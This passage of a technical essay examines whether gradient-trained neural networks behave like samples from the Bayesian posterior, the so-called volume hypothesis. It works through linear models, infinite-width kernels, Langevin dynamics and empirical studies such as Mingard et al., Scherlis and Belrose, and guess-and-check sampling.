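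If θ0 is drawn from N(0, I), its weights are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Its part u in the span of the training inputs is then independent of its part v perpendicular to them. Gradient descent replaces u with the one value that fits the data and leaves v unchanged. Rejection sampling conditions on Xθ = y in the limit as the tolerance on the training outputs shrinks to zero. This fixes u at the same value, because v has no effect on the training outputs, and leaves the distribution of v unchanged, because v is independent of u. In this limit, the two procedures therefore produce the same distribution over weights, and so over functions.

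Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, credit this result to Matthews, Hron, Turner and Ghahramani, whose paper *Sample-then-optimize posterior sampling for Bayesian linear models* was part of the December 2017 NIPS workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) traces the method back further, to Papandreou and Yuille in 2010. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, find even earlier related ideas in astrophysics.

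There is also a version for the soft posterior. It adds random noise to the targets and a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their starting point θ0. The weights that minimise the combined loss are then an exact posterior sample. Ordinary training adds neither the noise nor the penalty.

### One equation in two weights

Suppose the only training example has input (1, 1) and target 2, so the constraint is θ1 + θ2 = 2. If the weights start at (0.4, −0.2), their sum is 0.2, which is 1.8 too low. Both weights have the same gradient, so each step raises them equally. With a step size of 0.25, each step halves the shortfall. The weights move to (0.85, 0.25), then to (1.075, 0.475), and converge to (1.3, 0.7). The difference between them stays at 0.6.

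Gradient descent ends at (1 + D/2, 1 − D/2), where D is the initial difference θ1 − θ2. When both initial weights are drawn from N(0, 1), D has mean 0 and variance 2, so the endpoints have mean (1, 1) and each final weight has variance 0.5.

Conditioning gives the same answer because the sum and difference of two independent Gaussians with equal variance are independent, so learning that the sum is 2 doesn't change the distribution of D. Rejection sampling with a tolerance of 0.01 would reject the start at (0.4, −0.2) and need about 480 draws on average to find an acceptable one. The two methods' runs have nothing in common after the first draw, but their results have the same distribution.

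### Unequal variances

The match depends on the prior. Suppose θ1 has variance 4 and θ2 still has variance 1. A sum of 2 is now more likely to come mostly from θ1, and conditioning takes this into account. For a Gaussian prior with covariance matrix Σ, one can turn a prior draw θ0 into a posterior draw by setting

θ = θ0 + ΣXᵀ(XΣXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xθ0)

which is the noiseless case of a formula in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024). Here it splits the shortfall 4:1 between the weights, so the posterior mean is (1.6, 0.4). Gradient descent uses the same formula with Σ replaced by the identity matrix. It still splits the shortfall equally and still gives a mean of (1, 1).

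Giving θ1 a step size four times as large as θ2's fixes the mismatch. Writing θ1 as 2ω1 and training ω1, which has variance 1, has the same effect. Either way, gradient descent now takes the start at (0.4, −0.2) to (1.84, 0.16), and the distribution of endpoints over all starts is exactly the posterior. Even in a model with two weights, whether gradient descent samples from the posterior depends on how the step sizes relate to the initial variances.

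| Prior variances | Training | Posterior mean | Mean after training | Posterior variance of θ1 | Variance of θ1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Equal step sizes | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 and 1 | Equal step sizes | (1.6, 0.4) | (1, 1) | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 4 and 1 | Step sizes 4:1 | (1.6, 0.4) | (1.6, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 and 1 | Every run starts at (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |

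### Starting from zero

The last row shows a different failure. All the randomness in the linear result comes from the starting point, so if every run starts at zero, every run ends at (1, 1), and there is no distribution to compare with the posterior.

If both weights start with variance s², gradient descent and conditioning on that same prior both give a variance of s²/2 around (1, 1) for any s > 0, however small. At s = 0, the prior is a single point that does not fit the data, so rejection sampling never accepts anything.

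Joar Skalse, a co-author of *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, concedes that the correspondence for deep networks holds only for some initialisation distributions, and that it certainly fails when all weights start at zero. A ReLU network does even worse from this start than the linear model. Every hidden unit outputs zero and passes back no gradient, so training can change only the offset of the output unit, and the network always computes a constant function. Nobody trains networks this way, but the concession means that the idealisation describes gradient descent with a suitable random start, not gradient descent in general.

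### Two Gaussian processes at infinite width

A sufficiently wide deep network behaves during training almost as if it were linear in its weights, although it is not. We can therefore compare the posterior and the optimiser distribution exactly in the limit of infinite width.

A Gaussian process describes an infinitely wide random network, so the network's outputs on any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The kernel K(x, x′) gives the covariance of the outputs at x and x′. Conditioning this process on the training data gives another Gaussian process, the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) posterior. Rejection sampling would draw from this posterior if it accepted only networks whose outputs equal the training targets.

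Gradient descent involves a second kernel, the neural tangent kernel:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. It measures how much a small gradient step that raises the output at x′ also raises the output at x. Lee and colleagues, building on work by Jacot and colleagues, prove that for squared loss and a small enough step size, this kernel stays fixed throughout training as the width goes to infinity. Each weight moves by a vanishing amount, and the network is effectively linear in those movements.

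Write f0 for the network's function at the start, X for the training inputs and y for their targets. A posterior sample and a trained network then have the following outputs at a new input x:

Conditioning: f(x) = f0(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f0(X))

Gradient descent: f(x) = f0(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f0(X))

Conditioning and gradient descent both use the errors on the training inputs to correct the output at x. Conditioning bases the correction on K, which measures how outputs vary together across random networks, while gradient descent bases it on Θ, which measures how outputs move together in training. The two-weight model had the same mismatch. In a linear model, K(x, x′) is xᵀΣx′ and Θ(x, x′) is xᵀx′, so they agree when Σ is the identity.

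We can calculate the difference for a network with one wide hidden layer of ReLU units and no bias terms. The network is scaled so that K(x, x) = 1 for inputs of length 1, and every trainable weight starts at variance 1. If there is one training input, with target 1, and the test input is at right angles to it, then K and Θ between the two inputs are both 1/π, or about 0.32. K of the training input with itself is 1, but Θ is 2, because the hidden layer's weights contribute as much as the output layer's. Conditioning therefore changes the test output by 32% of the correction at the training input, and gradient descent changes it by only 16%.

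The test output has mean 0.32 and variance 0.90 under the posterior, and mean 0.16 and variance 0.92 across trained networks, so the two distributions differ slightly. If the sign of the output decides the class, 63% of posterior samples put the test input in the same class as the training input, compared with 57% of trained networks.

Lee and colleagues found a difference of this kind in real networks. They trained 100 tanh networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, on 128 examples. The mean and spread of the outputs closely followed the formula for gradient descent, while the NNGP posterior was similar but noticeably different. They conclude that, in general, a fully trained wide network isn't a sample from the posterior of any probabilistic model. As *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) points out, the mean of the trained networks equals the mean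 of a posterior whose prior has kernel Θ. But the covariances differ because the networks started out with covariance K.

There are two cases in which the trained networks do follow the NNGP posterior:

- Only the last layer trains, and the earlier layers keep their random weights. The output is then linear in the trained weights, and their contribution to Θ is exactly K.
- Θ is a constant multiple of K, so that the constant cancels in the formula. This happens if the activation function is the identity and there are no offsets.

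Neither case describes a useful deep network. In a third approach, He and colleagues add to each network a random function that training can't change. This function supplies the variance missing at initialization, so the initial covariance becomes Θ, and the trained networks are exact samples from a posterior with Θ as its prior kernel. This restores a Bayesian interpretation, but the prior differs from the one that random weights give, so rejection sampling with the original network would still draw from a different distribution.

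The infinite-width limit is an idealisation, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some layers of modern networks may operate far from the linear regime. Exact agreement fails even in this limit, where the mathematics is most favourable, but we can't infer from this how much gradient descent and rejection sampling differ in networks whose internal features change during training.

### Sampling by adding noise

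Langevin dynamics reaches the posterior in a way that doesn't need linearity. Define U(θ) = L(θ) − ln P_par(θ), with L summed over the training examples, so that the soft posterior is proportional to exp(−U). Each step is a gradient step on U plus Gaussian noise:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − (ε/2) ∇U(θ(t)) + √ε z(t)

where each component of z(t) is an independent draw from N(0, 1). The noise has variance ε and the gradient has coefficient ε/2, and this ratio is what makes the method work.

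A single weight whose posterior is N(0, v) shows why. The gradient of U is θ/v, so each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ε/(2v) and adds noise of variance ε. If the variance of the weight settles at V, then

V = (1 − ε/(2v))² V + ε, which gives V = v / (1 − ε/(4v))

For small ε this is very nearly v, the variance of the posterior. Without noise, V would be zero and the weight would end at the minimum. Doubling the variance of the noise would double V. The result doesn't depend on the starting point, so Langevin dynamics would eventually sample from the posterior even if every weight started at zero.

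Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, adapted the method to small batches. A batch gradient is also noisy, but the variance of that noise in each step scales with ε², where ε is the step size, while the variance of the added noise scales with ε. As ε shrinks, the added noise dominates, and they argue that the weights converge to samples from the posterior.

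The problem is the mixing time, the number of steps before the distribution of the weights is close to its long-run form regardless of where they started. Welling and Teh note that smaller steps improve the approximation but slow the exploration. They tested the method on a model with two parameters, 100 data points and a posterior with two peaks. It recovered both peaks accurately, but the run took a million updates, with one example per step and 10,000 passes through the data.

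In a larger model, the weights may have to cross a region of high loss to get from one good solution to another. The expected time to cross such a barrier grows roughly exponentially with its height in U. If the loss on the barrier is higher by only 0.01 per example, the barrier's height over 50,000 training images is 500, and e^500 is about 10^217. This isn't an estimate for any actual network, because there may be routes around a barrier in a space with millions of dimensions. But it shows why we may learn little about a training run of ordinary length from a guarantee about the long run. SGD also lacks the matched noise, since the noise in its gradients is stronger in some directions than in others.

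### Three claims about real networks

None of these exact results covers ordinary training of a deep network, so claims about real networks have to be weaker or rest on measurement. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish several versions of the volume hypothesis. With the position of Mingard and colleagues, that makes three distinct claims.

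The strongest claim is that training samples from the posterior. Scherlis and Belrose think this is likely false for real networks and use it only as a starting point. They grant that it is true in principle for Langevin dynamics, though with unrealistically long mixing times. Mingard and colleagues don't hold this view either, and titled their paper "Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost".

A weaker claim is that training reaches each basin with probability proportional to its volume, but may favour some weight settings over others within a basin. Scherlis and Belrose call this the basin volume hypothesis and regard it as more realistic. The two-weight model with variances 4 and 1 satisfies it trivially, because every run ends in the only basin, the line θ1 + θ2 = 2. The distribution along that line still differs from the one rejection sampling gives, so the hypothesis can't be used to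 predict how often training finds each of the functions that share a basin.

If "basin" means a basin of attraction, the probability that training ends in a region equals the prior probability of its basin by definition, and the claim has no content. It has content if one can identify the volume without running the training. Scherlis and Belrose measure the neighbourhood of a trained network by moving away from it in many directions until its behaviour changes by more than a set amount. They estimated that a network trained to do badly on certain held-out images has a smaller neighbourhood than one trained normally. This fits the hypothesis, but they didn't measure how often training would reach either neighbourhood, and they say that confirming or refuting any specific version of the hypothesis needs more research.

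The most modest claim is that the two distributions agree to first order, meaning on a logarithmic scale. This is the position of Mingard and colleagues, who defend it with measurements on trained networks. Scherlis and Belrose endorse a close relative of it. For two low-loss regions A and B, they write

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log(volume ratio) + log(density ratio)

where P is the probability that training ends in a region, and the density ratio covers any preference of the optimiser beyond volume. Their claim is that the volume term stays larger than the density term even at the end of training. If A has 10^20 times the volume of B, and the optimiser favours B by a factor of 1,000, then training still finds A 10^17 times as often. If A has only ten times the volume of B, the same factor makes B a hundred times as likely as A.

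## Trained networks compared with the Bayesian posterior

First-order agreement is a claim about two probabilities, P_OPT(f|S) and P_B(f|S), and for small enough problems one can estimate both by counting. Mingard and colleagues released the founding study in 2020 and published it in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2021. In each experiment they trained 10,000 to a million networks, counted how often the networks produced each labelling of a small test set, and compared these frequencies with estimates of the posterior.

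### Four datasets with two classes each

Mingard and colleagues turned every task into a choice between two classes. For MNIST, the network had to tell odd digits from even ones. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, it had to separate T-shirts, coats, pullovers, shirts and bags from trousers, dresses and footwear. The IMDb task was to decide whether a film review was positive, and the ionosphere task was to classify radar returns described by 34 numbers.

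The table gives their main set-ups. The fully connected network for the two image datasets had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, and the one for the ionosphere data had three layers of 256. An LSTM is a network that reads text one word at a time. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image. The last column is the average test error of functions drawn from the posterior, which they sampled directly only with squared loss.

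| Data and network | Optimiser and loss | Training / test examples | Test error after training | Test error of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | SGD, squared | 10,000 / 100 | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | Adam, cross-entropy | 10,000 / 100 | 2.11% | not sampled |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | Adam, cross-entropy | 10,000 / 100 | 2.25% | not sampled |
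| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional with max-pooling | Adam, cross-entropy | 10,000 / 100 | 1.96% | not sampled |
| IMDb, LSTM | Adam, cross-entropy | 45,000 / 50 | 4.28% | not sampled |
| Ionosphere, fully connected | Adam, squared | 301 / 50 | 4.59% | 5.41% |

The test sets had to be small because each additional test example splits the functions more finely. According to Mingard and colleagues, doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs needed for results of the same quality. For IMDb, they also removed the most common words from the reviews so that some functions would be probable enough to appear more than once.

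### Estimating the posterior without rejection sampling

Rejection sampling is infeasible with 10,000 training examples, so Mingard and colleagues used the Gaussian process for an infinitely wide version of each network. They chose fairly wide layers so that the approximation would be reasonable.

With squared loss, the posterior of a Gaussian process has an exact formula. They used −1 and 1 as the targets for the two classes, conditioned on the training set, and sampled the outputs on all the test examples jointly. They then assigned each test example to a class according to whether its output was positive. They let the training outputs vary around the targets with a variance of 0.002, because real training stops at a small loss rather than zero.

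Cross-entropy is the more common loss for classification, but the exact formula is not available for it. Mingard and colleagues instead took the hard constraint of zero training error and used expectation propagation, a standard method that replaces the true posterior with a Gaussian. This gives estimates of P(f) and P(S), and hence of P_B(f|S). The approximation tends to underestimate probabilities, and the match with training was looser in the cross-entropy experiments. Mingard and colleagues think the approximation is quite possibly the cause. The squared-loss results are therefore better evidence.

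### A million networks on MNIST

The cleanest experiment compared a million networks trained with SGD on MNIST with a million samples from the posterior. About 10^30 functions fit the training data, so the average function has a posterior probability of about 10^-30. The sampled functions were far more probable than that, and for most of them the probabilities under SGD and under the posterior differed by less than a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods.

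The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 99.96% of the posterior sample and 97.70% of the SGD sample. SGD thus found nearly all the functions that are likely under the posterior, but about one run in 43 ended at a function that did not appear in a million draws from the posterior.

Mingard and colleagues did not plot a frequency for any function that appeared fewer than ten times in a million samples, so their comparison covers probabilities from about 10^-5 to 1, five orders of magnitude at most. Their statement that P_B(f|S) can vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude comes from a separate calculation. They took the correct labels of the 100 test images, flipped a chosen number at random, and estimated the posterior probability of the resulting function by expectation propagation, with 20 such functions for each number of errors.

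The average probability fell roughly exponentially as the number of errors rose. Good functions can dominate only if the fall is that steep, because bad ones are so much more numerous. More than half of all possible functions make between 47 and 53 errors, and only about one in 10^25 makes three or fewer. The estimated probabilities of all the functions should add up to 1, but they added up to about 0.1, which is a small discrepancy on this scale. Nobody can measure P_OPT(f|S) for functions with dozens of errors, since no feasible number of training runs would produce one. Mingard and colleagues conjecture that SGD follows the same exponential curve.

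Another of their findings makes the close match less surprising. Some test images were much harder than others, and errors on different images were nearly independent, so the probability of a whole function was close to a product of 100 separate numbers, one for each image. The posterior and SGD will therefore give functions similar probabilities whenever the same images are hard for both, and roughly equally hard. Suppose SGD misclassified each hard image twice as often as the posterior did. A function with three errors would then be about eight times as probable under SGD, which is still within one order of magnitude. The match in which images are hard is informative, but it amounts to about 100 facts about MNIST, not separate confirmation for each of 913 functions.

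### A theory of gradient descent that fits less well

Mingard and colleagues found that networks trained with SGD on MNIST matched the posterior more closely than the prediction from the neural tangent kernel Θ. They drew 10 million functions from the distribution that Θ predicts, and these accounted for only 65.8% of the probability under SGD, while the smaller posterior sample accounted for 97.70%. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the infinite-width limit, where gradient descent follows Θ and the posterior follows K.

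The average test errors do not reveal this mismatch. They were 1.69% for the tangent-kernel prediction, 1.61% for the posterior and 1.88% for SGD. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may come from the infinitely small step size that the tangent-kernel theory assumes. They also note that the theory assigned very high probability to a single function with two errors, which left little for other functions. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason not to use exact theorems about infinite width to settle, in either direction, how finite networks behave.

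### Batch size, optimiser and further training

The posterior does not depend on batch size or step size, so any effect of these settings is a departure from it. On MNIST with Adam and cross-entropy loss, Mingard and colleagues measured an average test error of 1.13% with batches of 32, 2.20% with batches of 128 and 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the step size lowered the error for batches of 512 to 2.14%, and the probabilities of the most common functions then closely matched those for batches of 128. With squared loss, larger batches instead gave lower error.

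The choice of optimiser had similar effects. The posterior correlated well with the results of all four variants of SGD tested on MNIST. Adam and Adagrad produced nearly the same distribution, and so did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably. This grouping depended on the other settings, since Adam with batches of 32 closely resembled RMSprop with batches of 128.

Continuing to train after the network reached zero training error changed little. With Adagrad and squared loss, 64 more passes through the data gave an average test error of 1.53% and about the same correlation with the posterior as stopping immediately.

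Mingard and colleagues call these differences second-order because they distinguish the question of why networks with so many weights generalise at all from the question of why one well-functioning set-up does somewhat better than another. Guessing on these tasks would give an error of 50%. On MNIST, the posterior brings this below 2% without SGD, and the choice of batch size then moves the error between 2.7% and 1.1%. That is a small part of the whole improvement, but the better setting makes less than half as many errors as the worse one. Arguments about AI alignment can depend on differences of this size, as a later section explains.

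Changing the architecture, by contrast, affected both the Bayesian posterior and the distribution of functions found by Adam. Adding max-pooling to the convolutional network made its most common function, which makes one error, more probable under both. One would expect this if an architecture helps mainly by changing the prior.

### Noisy labels and small training sets

The agreement was much weaker when the training data had less structure. Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the MNIST training labels with random ones and repeated the comparison with a test set of 50 images. The average test error was 5.80% for the posterior and 13.4% for the trained networks. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the posterior's probability but only 24.3% of the optimiser's, so about three in four training runs ended at a function that never appeared in the posterior sample.

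As the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 clean MNIST images, most of the probability fell on fewer functions, and the correlation between the two distributions became significantly tighter.

Both results fit the heuristic explanation that Mingard and colleagues offer for the agreement. Functions that occupy many orders of magnitude more weight space than others should usually also have larger basins of attraction. Random labels make the volumes more equal, so the optimiser's biases have more influence.

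The study draws a parallel with evolution. RNA molecules fold into shapes, and some shapes result from far more genetic sequences than others. Models of evolution predict that a population will reach a shape with a probability roughly proportional to the share of sequences that produce it, and natural RNA shows the same pattern. The comparison is useful because it concerns which shape evolution finds first, so it does not require the process to reach a steady state. Explanations based on Langevin dynamics do require that, but training stopped for most of the networks in the study as soon as they fitted the data.

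Mingard and colleagues also state the limits of their evidence. Most of their tasks were image classification with a low error rate, and they suspect that the optimiser may matter more where errors are common. They mainly used one training set and one test set for each task, and used a few others as a check.

### Two objections and Skalse's replies

An early reviewer of the study accepted its main point but called the Gaussian-process approximation delicate and doubted how well it would apply to real networks. Joar Skalse answered that other researchers had used Gaussian processes with large image classifiers, such as ResNet50 and DenseNet121, apparently with good results. That is a reason to trust the approximation on larger architectures, but it doesn't replace a comparison between training and the posterior of the same finite network.

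The reviewer also pointed out that SGD usually stops at the edge of the region with zero training error, whereas rejection sampling draws from the whole region. He thought this mattered little, because nearly all of a high-dimensional region's volume lies close to its edge. In a ball with 1.85 million dimensions, about the number of weights in the MNIST network, all but a hundred-millionth of the volume lies within 0.001% of the radius from the surface. Skalse added that the runs with further training give SGD time to move into the region, and that they made little difference to the probabilities. This answers the objection that SGD stops at the edge, but SGD may still favour some parts of the edge over others. The reviewer knew of no work claiming that it reaches all parts equally.

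### Posteriors of finite networks

Some evidence supports the doubt about Gaussian processes. Earlier studies had found that their test performance on datasets such as CIFAR-10 was fairly close to that of networks trained with SGD. But *How good is the Bayes posterior in deep neural networks really?* (Wenzel et al., 2020) found larger differences when it approximated the posterior of finite networks by Monte Carlo sampling, as Mingard and colleagues acknowledge. This could mean that training departs from the true posterior, or that the sampler had not run long enough to represent it.

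One line of theory holds that SGD samples from a modified posterior. A tempered posterior is proportional to exp(−U/T), where U is the loss function of Langevin dynamics from the previous section and T is a temperature. Setting T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* points out that SGD would sample from a tempered posterior if its gradient noise had the same strength in every direction and at every point, with T proportional to that strength. Real gradient noise is not this uniform. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which some places are harder to reach than others. They conclude that, for reasonable settings, SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior corrected for how accessible each place is, and they report supporting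 experiments. Their result describes a local steady state, so it doesn't determine which part of weight space a run settles in.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimated volumes in finite networks directly, without taking the infinite-width limit or assuming a steady state. Every weight in their networks is either −1 or 1, so a volume is a number of weight settings. Their smallest network has 75,958 weights and therefore about 10^22,866 settings. They estimated g(A,Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

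Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, comes from statistical physics. It is a random walk through weight space that repeats these steps:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A,Q)/g(A′,Q′)), using the current estimate of g.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the combination where the walk now stands by a factor larger than 1, which makes the walk less likely to return there.
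4. Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, reduce the factor and carry on.

The 27-setting example from the first section shows why this works. In that example, 15 settings made no training mistakes, six made one, and six made two. If the estimates of g are right, the walk accepts a move from a two-mistake setting to a no-mistake setting with probability 6/15 and always accepts the reverse move. The larger group has more settings, but the walk is less likely to accept a move into each one, so in the long run it spends a third of its time in each group. Equal visits are therefore a sign that the estimates are correct. The walk also visits rare groups as often as common ones, whereas rejection sampling would almost never reach the rare ones.

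Pakman and colleagues applied this to three architectures on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using all ten classes and 30, 300 or 600 training images. Almost all the settings that classify every training image correctly had similar test accuracy, so rejection sampling would almost certainly find one with about that accuracy. Gradient-based training generally achieved higher test accuracy than this, but its advantage generally shrank as the number of training images grew.

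They offer this as a way to reconcile two earlier findings. Peleg and Hein, using at most 32 training images, found that guess and check generalises worse than SGD. Yang and colleagues (2026) used methods from molecular dynamics to estimate volumes with much larger training sets. According to Pakman and colleagues, the volume of low-loss solutions in many of Yang and colleagues' models peaked at a test performance at least as good as that of carefully tuned SGD, though in one example the effect disappeared once the network was wide enough.

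The dependence on data size also matches the tighter correlation that Mingard and colleagues saw with larger training sets. This dependence is the best current account of when the posterior is a good model of training, but the evidence for it comes from networks with binary weights and at most 600 training images. Pakman and colleagues compared accuracies rather than functions. Two methods can have the same test accuracy and make different mistakes, so equal accuracy is weaker evidence than the function-by-function match on MNIST.

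### The volume around one trained network

None of these methods can handle a language model. Scherlis and Belrose ask a narrower question that one can at least try to answer at that scale: how likely are weights drawn from the initialisation distribution to land in the region around one particular trained network where the network's behaviour is almost exactly the same?

They measure behaviour by the KL divergence, which is zero when two networks predict the same probabilities and grows as their predictions diverge. From the trained weights they move in a random direction u until the average divergence on a held-out set of inputs exceeds a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats, and note the distance r(u). For a network with n weights, the volume of the neighbourhood is

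V = c_n × average of r(u)^n over all directions

where c_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. Only points that one can reach from the trained network in a straight line, without exceeding the cutoff on the way, belong to the neighbourhood. Some weights have no effect at all, such as those attached to a pixel that is always blank, and the plain volume is then infinite. Scherlis and Belrose therefore mostly weight each point by its probability under the Gaussian from which training starts.

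The formula is exact, but a sample of random directions nearly always gives an answer that is far too low. For example, a neighbourhood in 4,810 dimensions that extends a distance of 10 along half of its axes and 1 along the other half has 10^2,405 times the volume of the unit ball. A random direction is a mixture of all the axes, and the short ones limit the distance to the boundary, so r is about 1.4. That makes r^4,810 roughly 10^714, which is too small by about 1,690 orders of magnitude. A few extremely rare directions along the long axes would raise the average to the correct value, but no feasible sample contains them.

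Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They can guess which directions are flat from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already keeps. A large overestimate is unlikely, because the probability that an estimate is at least k times the true volume is at most 1/k. So when two versions of the method disagree, the larger estimate is more credible.

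They tried several versions on a network with 4,810 weights, trained on small images of handwritten digits. Using Adam's averages gave much larger volume estimates than unaided sampling. To their surprise, the full matrix of second derivatives, which should describe the flat directions best, hardly helped. Even in the better versions, the final estimate was almost equal to the largest of 3,000 samples, which suggests that more samples would have raised it.

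For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate the probability at about one in 10^(3.6×10^8), a 1 followed by 360 million zeros. That is nearly 12 orders of magnitude per weight. The figure covers only networks near this one that give nearly the same predictions on about 11,000 tokens of text, so it is not the chance that random weights would perform as well as Pythia. It excludes networks elsewhere in weight space with the same loss, even those that compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order. Including the reorderings would change the estimate little, since 1,024 units have only about 10^2,640 orderings. But vastly more networks may reach the same loss with different predictions, and the estimate doesn't measure how many.

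The figure also depends on the cutoff. In Pythia, the volume grew roughly in proportion to the cutoff raised to the power n/2, so using a cutoff of 1 nat instead of 0.01 would reduce the number of zeros to about 330 million. The method also underestimates volumes, so the true probability is very likely higher, by an unknown number of orders of magnitude.

Comparisons between networks are more useful than the absolute figures. The normal and deliberately impaired networks from the previous section were copies of a ConvNeXt image classifier with 3.4 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. An extra term in the loss "poisoned" the impaired one, which generalised worse despite its low training loss. Scherlis and Belrose found that the poisoned network had the smaller neighbourhood at the end of training, both on test images that played no part in the poisoning and on ordinary training images, where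 the two networks behave indistinguishably.

For much of the earlier training, the poisoned network had the larger neighbourhood, though the neighbourhoods of both networks tended to shrink as training went on. The poisoned network's neighbourhood became the smaller one at around step 30,000, when its losses on the validation images and the poisoned images also began to diverge strongly. Scherlis and Belrose explain that the extra term at first just slowed learning. A network that has learned little can therefore have a large neighbourhood, so volume is a guide to generalisation only when comparing networks that fit the training data about equally well.

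A difference in the estimator's error between the two networks could in principle create a gap by itself. The poisoned network's estimated volume was smaller both with and without the correction for flat directions, which is somewhat reassuring, although a single outlying sample dominated the uncorrected estimate for the normal network. Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close any of their estimates are to the true volumes. They propose a more direct test, measuring the neighbourhood of starting points from which training leads to a given final behaviour. The probability of starting in that neighbourhood would be almost exactly the chance that SGD produces the behaviour, and could be compared with the volume around the trained network.

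## Experiments that draw weights at random

The posteriors in the last section were all estimates, and the accuracy of several is unknown. With a small enough training set, one can run rejection sampling itself instead. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) did this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* and called the procedure guess and check.

### Guess and check on up to 32 images

The network was a version of LeNet, a small convolutional design from 1998, with a little over 10,000 weights. Its task was to distinguish two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, given 2 to 32 training examples. The conference slides, *Loss Landscapes are all you need* (2023), describe drawing every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and repeating this until a network classifies all the training images correctly and meets a loss threshold.

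A network this large can fit the training images perfectly and still misclassify 10,000 test images, as Chiang, Ni and colleagues point out in *Loss landscape is all you need*, the slides for another talk on the paper. Yet the networks found by guess and check were about as accurate on test images as those trained by SGD, and much more accurate than linear models.

The similarity holds only between networks with similar training loss. Scaling up the weights lowers the loss of a network that already fits the training data, so Chiang and colleagues rescaled each layer's weights to a standard length before computing the loss for both methods. Guess and check still found mostly networks with a high rescaled loss, so they sorted the networks into bins by loss and compared the two methods within each bin. They acknowledge that SGD would do much better without the bins.

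Comparing networks within bins of rescaled loss tests whether SGD does better than rejection sampling under a stricter loss constraint. A network can fit the training labels without a low rescaled loss, but SGD tends to reach one anyway. Test accuracy kept improving as the rescaled loss fell, even among networks that already made no training mistakes. If we predict the result of training from zero training error alone, SGD's tendency to reach a lower-loss bin is therefore part of what the optimiser contributes.

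Guess and check takes too long for larger training sets and more classes, so Chiang and colleagues switched to two other methods that use no gradients. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search tries random points near the best solution so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD. But neither is rejection sampling, because each new guess starts from an earlier one. The solution can therefore depend on the path taken through weight space, as it can with SGD. These runs are good evidence that a network can generalise without gradients, but they provide little evidence about volume and, as conceded in the slides, don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

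In his doctoral thesis, *Reliability of Machine Learning Models in the Real World*, Chiang (2023) goes further and attributes generalisation almost entirely to the architecture. The true rejection sampling behind that conclusion used at most 32 images and two classes.

### The effect of the starting weights

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and traced most of the similarity to how SGD started. They used 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and collected 2,000 LeNets that fitted them with each method. If random networks fitted the images no more often than coin flips guessed the labels correctly, finding 2,000 by random draws would take about 131 million draws. They ran SGD for 60 passes through the data, two images at a time, and kept only runs that ended with zero training error.

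When every weight started between −1 and 1, as in the original study, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With a standard initialisation, which adjusts the size of the weights in each layer, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3% and guess and check's did not change, so guess and check made more than four times as many test errors as SGD.

The likely reason is that large weights produce large outputs. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an image is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the amount by which the correct class's output exceeds the other's. The size of its slope is 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.27 at m = 1 but only about 2 × 10^-9 at m = 20. A network with large outputs can reach such values of m as soon as it classifies an image correctly. The gradient then almost vanishes, so SGD practically stops while the training images are still close to the boundary between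 the classes. Peleg and Hein conclude that the original study compared random networks with SGD runs that had, in effect, stopped early.

The scale of a layer's weights never affects these networks' classifications, so guess and check gives exactly the same distribution over classifiers whether weights are drawn from between −0.2 and 0.2 or from between −1 and 1. SGD's results changed considerably between starting distributions that are equivalent under guess and check, so one posterior can't match all of them.

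Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had accepted. These networks already made no training mistakes, but further training improved the test accuracy of almost all of them. So the networks that SGD tends to reach must occupy only a small part of the volume with zero training error. Lower loss doesn't fully explain SGD's better test accuracy. After a single pass through the data (eight updates), the normalised losses from SGD were comparable to those from guess and check, and among networks in the same loss bin, SGD's were still more accurate on average.

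This gap is much larger than the one Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 MNIST images. The amount of data could plausibly explain the difference, since the gap also generally narrowed with more data in Pakman and colleagues' binary-weight networks. However, guess and check is too slow to test this explanation.

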